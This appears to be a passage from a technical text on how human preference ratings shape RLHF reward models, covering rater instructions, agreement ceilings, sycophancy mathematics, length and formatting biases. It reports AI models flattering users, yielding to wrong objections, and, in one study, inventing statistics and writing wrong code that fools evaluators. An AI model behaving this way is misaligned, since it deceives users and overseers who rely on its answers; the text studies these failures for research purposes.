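As a result, InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Truthfulness suffered less from the mismatch. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters presumably marked down made-up claims they could spot, even though helpfulness was their first priority.

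The instructions may also have caused a new fault, excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the contractors were following their instructions, and following them more closely would have made the problem worse. Political guidance can shape a model in the same way, which is why xAI's instructions to its raters later drew attention.

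Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of views would make up for the lack of close checking. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have checked the addresses by clicking on them.

Leaving "helpful" undefined can also make raters seem to differ in values when they are answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Better instructions would solve that problem, but a real difference in values calls for some way of combining or separating the raters' views.

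### Choices, scales and ties

OpenAI's contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking produces many comparisons for the time spent reading, since four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. But one misread answer can affect as many as eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together during training.

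The interface encouraged contractors to mark ties, but the researchers dropped the ties before training. Suppose 100 raters each judge one of 100 similar pairs, and 80 call it a tie, 15 prefer the type A answer and 5 prefer type B. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is ln 3. The gap would be the same if 75 of 100 raters preferred A and 25 preferred B, so it doesn't show whether raters were nearly indifferent or clearly preferred A.

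Anthropic's crowdworkers could rate how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, which also lost information about close calls.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the pairs with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If raters are unreliable on close pairs, a developer may do better to discard those labels, even though the reward model may then exaggerate small differences.

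### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into harmful behavior (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A second round, which used replies picked by best-of-N selection, added 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.

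Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half the comparisons right, so these models must have learned something that made them favor the worse response. Refusals are a likely cause, because refusing is often better when someone is planning a bank robbery and worse when someone wants help with a document.

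Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, and larger reward models performed better on the mixture. A large enough network can apparently infer from the request which standard applies. Keeping the collections separate also meant that crowdworkers didn't have to weigh the two aims against each other in every choice.

Because red-teamers were asked to choose the worse reply and each conversation continued from the chosen reply, conversations tended to become more harmful as they went on. The data contained plenty of bad behavior but less guidance on how a good assistant should respond. Bai and colleagues thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have users mostly choose the better reply.

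### What the ratings turned out to contain

Developers can also inspect the finished data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) audited seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small network represents each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names the features from examples, and a regression estimates how each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

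These few features captured 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. The features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them, and a reward model can learn them in either case.

The datasets conflicted over refusals. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often pool datasets like these, so the reward model has to fit contradictory preferences.

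Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected a question also lost 14 points in Anthropic's data. OpenAI's instructions to reward humility may have produced too much hedging, while Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had few instructions, tended to penalize doubt. A model trained on their choices could learn to sound confident even when it should express uncertainty.

Other patterns are easy to misread. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The raters may have been right every time, but a reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even when it is relevant.

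Raters can only express preferences about differences they are shown. Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM used answers from 21 models, which differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in substance. A developer who wants to know what people think about a value therefore needs to show raters answers that differ on that value.

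Movva and colleagues also tried correcting the data by reversing up to 1,000 LMArena votes in which users had most clearly favored an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected votes scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% before and 25% for random guessing, and its other abilities did not suffer. This correction is effective and takes little work, but it replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's.

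### How agreement limits a reward model

OpenAI gave a screening test to the contractors who supplied its training data, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had neither taken the test nor supplied training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for agreement.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had only learned individual contractors' quirks by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models learned a standard the contractors shared, but it can't show whether that standard was right.

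Disagreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair, and each rater judges independently. Then

chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)²,

while a perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, matches a new rater with probability p.

If raters are equally likely to pick the more popular response on every pair, 72.6% agreement means they pick it about 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match their choices 84% of the time. But the same agreement could arise if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, in which case a perfect model would match only 72.6% of choices. The reward model's 72.4% accuracy might therefore have been close to the maximum or more than 11 points below it. Several ratings per pair would help settle this, but OpenAI collected only one for most comparisons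 because of the cost.

A reward model that reached the ceiling would only be good at predicting the raters. If no rater clicks on a dead link, they can all agree that the answer containing it is better sourced. Anthropic's reward models also strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to an answer that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written both answers, so this was an unusual test, but it shows that there was little protection against a confident error.

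Consistency doesn't guarantee good ratings either, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any test that repeats questions. But inconsistency can still reveal a problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would mostly have canceled out, so these raters' errors seem to have leaned in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably sound when one answer is clearly better, and mainly criticize ratings on questions of value.

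Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it sounds, because people can give a plausible justification for a choice they never made. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers, then secretly showed them the answer they had rejected when asking for their reasons. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 such trials. This doesn't show that their original choices were careless, since they no longer had both answers in front of them.

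Standard accuracy tests can also miss bad labels. In Wu's experiment, randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing half of them left the labels with no information, and best-of-N selection did no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores for the selected answers still rose as N increased.

### Strain and AI assistance

A rater's judgment may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, as they collected no data from raters, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling.

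They use algebra and made-up numbers to show how such a bias could carry over into a trained model. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by 15 points in those labels, the overall preference for validating answers rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. This gives validating answers a reward advantage of about 0.12. At an optimization strength of β = 5, a model that would otherwise give the validating answer half the time gives it about 65% of the time. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

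Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In one example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbot answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five testable predictions. The most direct is that raters prefer validation more as they see more distressing material, but testing it would require companies' private records. Their planned pilot would instead compare three publicly available versions of one model on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether strain on raters affected the model.

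Raters' use of AI tools is better documented, though mostly for written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses, most commonly because of a typical AI writing style or suspiciously fast work. Raters who choose between two answers may be less tempted to use AI, since choosing takes less effort than writing, but researchers can't use writing style to detect it.

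Researchers have added safeguards. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labeled posts about well-being, included three attention checks in every batch of 30 posts and excluded a batch if the participant failed two. It also banned AI assistance, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied text. These measures can catch inattention and some cheating, but a careful rater who applies a mistaken standard will pass them.

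Some projects let raters use AI tools. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build large preference datasets, mention both language models and web search. These tools could help a rater catch a false claim, but if many raters defer to the same chatbot, they repeat its errors and agree with each other more often.

### Better raters and shared errors

Many of these problems have ordinary remedies. Stiennon and colleagues got much better labels than an earlier project by staying in close contact with their raters. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats label quality partly as an incentive problem and studies how to assess raters and motivate them to label the way reward modeling assumes they do.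 Specialists can catch mistakes that other people miss, and a clear definition of "helpful" would get raters to judge responses by the same standard.

In 2022, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the tuned models at about the same rate. Despite these flaws, then, the ratings produced a large improvement by the standards of people outside the training group.

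The remedies work best when raters make different mistakes. If each rater is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of five raters is right 84% of the time and a majority vote of 25 about 98%. But on questions where a shared misconception leaves each rater right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the wrong answer look more certain, because a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time and a majority vote of 25 only about 15%.

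Errors that raters share can come from the instructions, the interface or common human tastes, such as liking to be agreed with. Better pay would probably get more raters to check links, but it would not correct an instruction to reward hedging. Choosing raters who agree with the researchers could even make the researchers' own blind spots harder to find. Developers need evidence from outside the rating process to detect such errors. A program can test whether a web address works, but a developer may have to ask someone months later whether advice helped them.

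## How training amplifies agreement with the user

Most people like being agreed with, and raters can pass this preference on to a reward model. Tuning a language model against that reward model can then make it sycophantic. Sycophancy became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, but researchers had suspected for years that preference tuning contributed to it. Tuning's contribution has been hard to measure because raters also like accurate answers and models are often sycophantic before preference tuning begins.

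### Models that take the user's side

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that language models adapt their stated opinions to the person asking. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes their test, in which users introduce themselves, state their beliefs and ask which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with the user about half the time, but models tuned on human feedback agreed more often.

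Sycophancy may have causes other than preference tuning. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues also found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, although a later test of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce this. Wei and colleagues found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) that sycophancy increased with model size and with training to follow instructions. Sycophantic models even agreed with sums that they could recognize as wrong.

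In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on everyday requests rather than opinion quizzes. In one case, a user asked Claude 2 to comment on an argument about why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2 called the argument strong when the user claimed to like it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user claimed to dislike it.

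The assistants also deferred to users on questions of fact. When users responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake 98% of the time and GPT-4 did so 42% of the time, often when the original answer was correct. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. If a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, assistants discussed it as hers even though they could identify Donne as the author.

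### What predicts a rater's choice

To see whether raters encourage agreement with the user, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. It labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

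No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped. Raters therefore seem to have mildly favored answers that agreed with the user, while also valuing accuracy.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 also favored agreement in some comparisons and correction in others. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for corrections and for persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake. The persuasive answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

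Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates (best-of-N selection) made the assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their misattributions. During reinforcement learning, however, misattributions and biased feedback both became more common. Best-of-N selection produced less sycophancy when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversations the reward model scored.

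Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same preference for agreement in three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

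These biases are small on average, but they can have large effects. If developers drop the ties in Anthropic's data, the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the remaining comparisons.

### How tuning changes a behavior

Shapira and colleagues worked out what tuning does to a bias of this kind. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer. For agreement, g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's stance and 0 if it corrects it. They measure sycophancy as the average of g over prompts in which the user's stance is false. For a given prompt, exact tuning changes the average of g by

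Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the same answers. A positive covariance means that answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights.

The proof takes two steps:

1. Tuning multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward) / Z. The tuned average of g is therefore the base average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z.
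2. Subtract the base average of g. Since Z is itself the average weight, what remains is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, all divided by Z. The numerator is the definition of covariance.

For agreement, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of base answers that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The change is small when p is close to zero, unless the reward difference is very large.

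When optimization is weak, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. If p is the initial share of answers that agree with the user, that share changes by roughly β × p × (1 − p) times the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of other answers. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

Suppose that raters favor agreement 60 to 40 and that rewards are uniform within each group. The reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The share of answers that agree after tuning depends on how many agreed before:

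| Agreeing share before tuning | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

Although four in ten raters prefer the correction, a model that gave it 50% of the time before strong tuning almost never gives it afterward. Even a 56–44 preference for agreement, the size of the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, would raise agreement from 50% to 77% at β = 5.

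Best-of-N selection has a similar formula. The change in g is N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1)), where U is the share of base answers that score no higher than a given answer. With uniform rewards, best-of-N picks an agreeing answer whenever it draws one. If 20% of base answers agree, it picks one 59% of the time with four draws and 97% of the time with 16. A 51–49 preference would give the same result, because the size of the gap doesn't affect which answer best-of-N picks.

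When rewards vary among the agreeing answers or among the corrections, strong optimization can reverse the effect of weak optimization. Suppose that half of the base model's answers agree with the user and all score 1. The other half are corrections, of which 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. The agreeing answers have a much higher mean reward, and weak optimization (β = 0.5) raises agreement to 60%. Strong optimization (β = 2) lowers it to 3%, because the corrections that score 5 now make up most of the answers. If a few agreeing answers had very high scores instead, strong optimization would increase agreement, so a developer can't judge the effect of strong tuning from average rewards alone.

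### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The covariance formula takes the reward as given, so Shapira and colleagues use mixed pairs to trace the reward back to raters. In a mixed pair, one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparisons between two agreeing answers can't show whether raters value agreement itself.

A mixed pair has one answer that agrees with the user and one that does not. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability P, the log odds are ln(P / (1 − P)). The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log odds over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy. When the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, each pair's log odds equal the agreeing answer's reward minus the other answer's reward. The statistic then equals the difference in mean reward between the two kinds of answer, so weak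 tuning will increase agreement if the statistic is positive.

The statistic can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction 60 to 40, and the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99 to 1. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, but its average log odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, because each lopsided loss outweighs many narrow wins. If the roles are reversed, so that 10% of corrections are terrible and the rest beat any agreeing answer 60 to 40, agreement loses 54% of comparisons but has the higher mean reward.

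These exceptions depend on very weak optimization, which limits their importance. In the first example, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. Beyond that point, tuning has made the terrible answers so rare that they have little effect. At β = 5, agreement rises from 50% to 87%, almost as high as it would be without the terrible answers.

The statistic can also mislead when raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the statistic is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They prove that a positive statistic still implies a positive gap if the statistic is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

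The bias favors the user's view, whichever side of a debate that is. Raters could prefer responses that agree with the user both when the user supports a policy and when the user opposes it. A dataset with equal numbers of supporters and opponents would look politically balanced but could still teach a model to agree with every user.

### Reward models that favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues then looked for reward gaps in practice, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct them. Open reward models trained on human comparisons scored all the answers.

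Reward models gave answers that agreed with the user the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

On most prompts, the reward favored correcting the user. The share of prompts on which it favored agreement is uncertain, because the instruction to agree may have produced a more encouraging style that the reward models scored higher regardless of agreement. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts contained no real misconception, including one that asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue.

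A second experiment used a different language model and best-of-N selection. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward tilted toward agreement, and less sycophantic where it tilted toward correction. This result follows partly from the design, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But it shows that a tilt measured on answers written on instruction carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO tuning.

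### Agreement from other sources

Yang and colleagues argue that preference tuning is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training, using Perez and colleagues' opinion questions and two other tests. After training on example answers but before preference tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

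Human preferences may still be partly responsible, because more advanced chatbots wrote many of the example answers, and those chatbots had themselves gone through preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy could have entered the examples that way, but they had no way to check.

One of the same models, OLMo 3, gave a different result in another test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objected. On factual questions, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference tuning. Yang and colleagues also tested the model's responses to objections, using math and medical questions, and found a rise of only 3.3 points at that stage.

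The preference data that Blank and colleagues examined contained no obvious bias toward agreement. About 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers agreed with a user's stance. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. For almost half of the data, a 32-billion-parameter model had written every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model every rejected one. The larger model was better overall, but it was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. Blank and colleagues reason that DPO learns a reward close to the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities of producing an answer. For giving in, that is about ln 22.5, or 3.1. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in this part of the data and trained on it alone,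 the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%.

The covariance formula is consistent with this result because it applies to rewards from any source. But raters' bias on mixed pairs can't explain the result, because almost no pair in the data contained an objection. A developer who checked the preference data for flattery would have found nothing to remove.

### A penalty for agreement

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with false stances no more often than the base policy does. Among all such policies, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the normally tuned model. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer when the user's stance is false:

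λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative.

Ordinary tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by exp(−β × λ). Agreement stays at its original level when the two factors cancel, which gives the formula for λ. In the 60–40 example, λ is 0.405, which equals the reward gap. The penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt, so tuning can still favor the better answers within each group.

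Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds agreement steady on average. Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to detect sycophancy, then subtracted its score from the reward. Best-of-N selection with the corrected reward produced less sycophantic answers. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder one.

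The minimal penalty only prevents training from increasing agreement with false claims. If the base policy agrees with 20% of them, the tuned model will too. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, since penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

The main weakness is the need for a reliable agreement detector. An answer can support a false belief through selective framing without stating that belief, and a detector may classify such an answer as neutral. In the 60–40 example, suppose half of the base answers agree and the detector misses one in five of them. At β = 5, 70% of the tuned model's answers still agree, and at β = 10 more than 92% do. Most of this agreement is in forms the detector misses, so the detector has become another proxy to game. Replacing raters with written principles has a similar weakness, because the principles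 can reward agreement too.

### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Raters might favor agreement out of courtesy, because a supportive answer seems kinder even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the user's misconception and choose the answer they think is correct. Shared misconceptions should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the rater is then the mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that self-rating produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does.

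They did not test the conjecture, and the existing evidence is indirect. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment had not stated the false beliefs themselves, but they still sometimes preferred answers that endorsed them, especially on harder topics. Using independent raters therefore does not guarantee that sycophancy is avoided. Community Alignment's raters started their own conversations, yet that dataset had the smallest agreement gap of the three that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

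A direct test would have prompt writers and independent raters judge the same mixed pairs. If the conjecture is right, the prompt writers' choices should give a higher mixed-pair statistic, mainly on questions where they hold a false belief. Even then, using independent raters would have a drawback, since they would have to guess what the prompt writer meant, as OpenAI's contractors did.

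## Length, format and persuasive errors

Length is easier to detect than sycophancy because it takes only a word count, rather than a classifier or a careful reader. Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that preference tuning made answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of tuning's apparent success came from length.

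### What a reward for length achieves

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to tune 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful. Tuning raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

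To separate the effect of length from other changes, the team grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after tuning within each range. Gains within these ranges made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from longer answers. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its answers were already close to a length limit before tuning.

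The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. Models tuned with this formula beat the untuned model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

Language models judged these comparisons and may also prefer long answers, but such a preference can't fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers from the untuned model were even longer on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of the time, respectively. The length reward also did worse on both datasets without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model could reach the target length only by writing more descriptively. Some of the extra length was probably useful.

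The preference data favored length only mildly, with the longer answer chosen in 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The models had trouble learning most comparisons, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Tuning then amplified the bias, as the covariance formula for sycophancy predicts when applied to length.

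None of the fixes worked everywhere. Penalizing length or discarding long answers often stopped the reward from rising. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked very well on Stack, where the tuned model's answers were shorter than before tuning and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same fix lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

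### Lists, bold type and a confident tone

Formatting is even easier to change than length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, links 87%, emojis 87% and lists 76%. Open reward models were less consistent. One preferred bold type 98% of the time but lists only about half the time.

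Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that people also like bold type and lists, though less than GPT-4 does. This evidence is weaker because voters compared whole answers, and the answers with lists may have had more to organize. Some leaderboards now adjust their rankings for style.

Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type from a dataset, then added pairs favoring bold type, which made up 0.7% of the data. The reward model's preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of pairs favoring lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Further tuning with DPO made bold type and lists more common in the language model's answers, even when the reward model had seen none of the added pairs.

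The UltraFeedback dataset showed weaker format biases. GPT-4 labeled it by scoring helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, which probably made the scores depend less on a general impression of polish. Asking raters more specific questions may therefore reduce the bias with little extra effort.

A confident tone can do more harm than bold type because it can lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge.

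### Errors that are harder to find

Readers can see padding, but a model could also raise its score by making mistakes that people overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

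The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning. For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on human judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

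Tuning made evaluators approve more answers in all three setups, while correctness barely improved:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

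The false-positive rate in the last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after tuning. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. For programs, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness did not change, nearly all the extra approvals were of incorrect programs.

Before tuning, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which exposed its mistakes. After tuning, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The tuned model's wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed errors.

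A developer can measure padding and penalize it without knowing whether an answer is right. Invented evidence requires someone to check the claim.

It is less clear that ordinary preference tuning makes errors harder to find. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims, but they didn't rerun the others. If they are right about the bugs, the human evaluations still show how badly people can judge a model trained on a faulty reward, but they don't show that standard methods produce such a model.

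### Why fixing one bias can worsen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how subtracting a length bias from the reward can backfire. In the paper's definition, reward bias substitution occurs when correcting for one irrelevant feature shifts another in the tuned model's answers and true quality does not improve. This can happen when such features are correlated with each other and with quality. Developers miss it if they test the correction on a fixed set of answers rather than on the tuned model's own answers.

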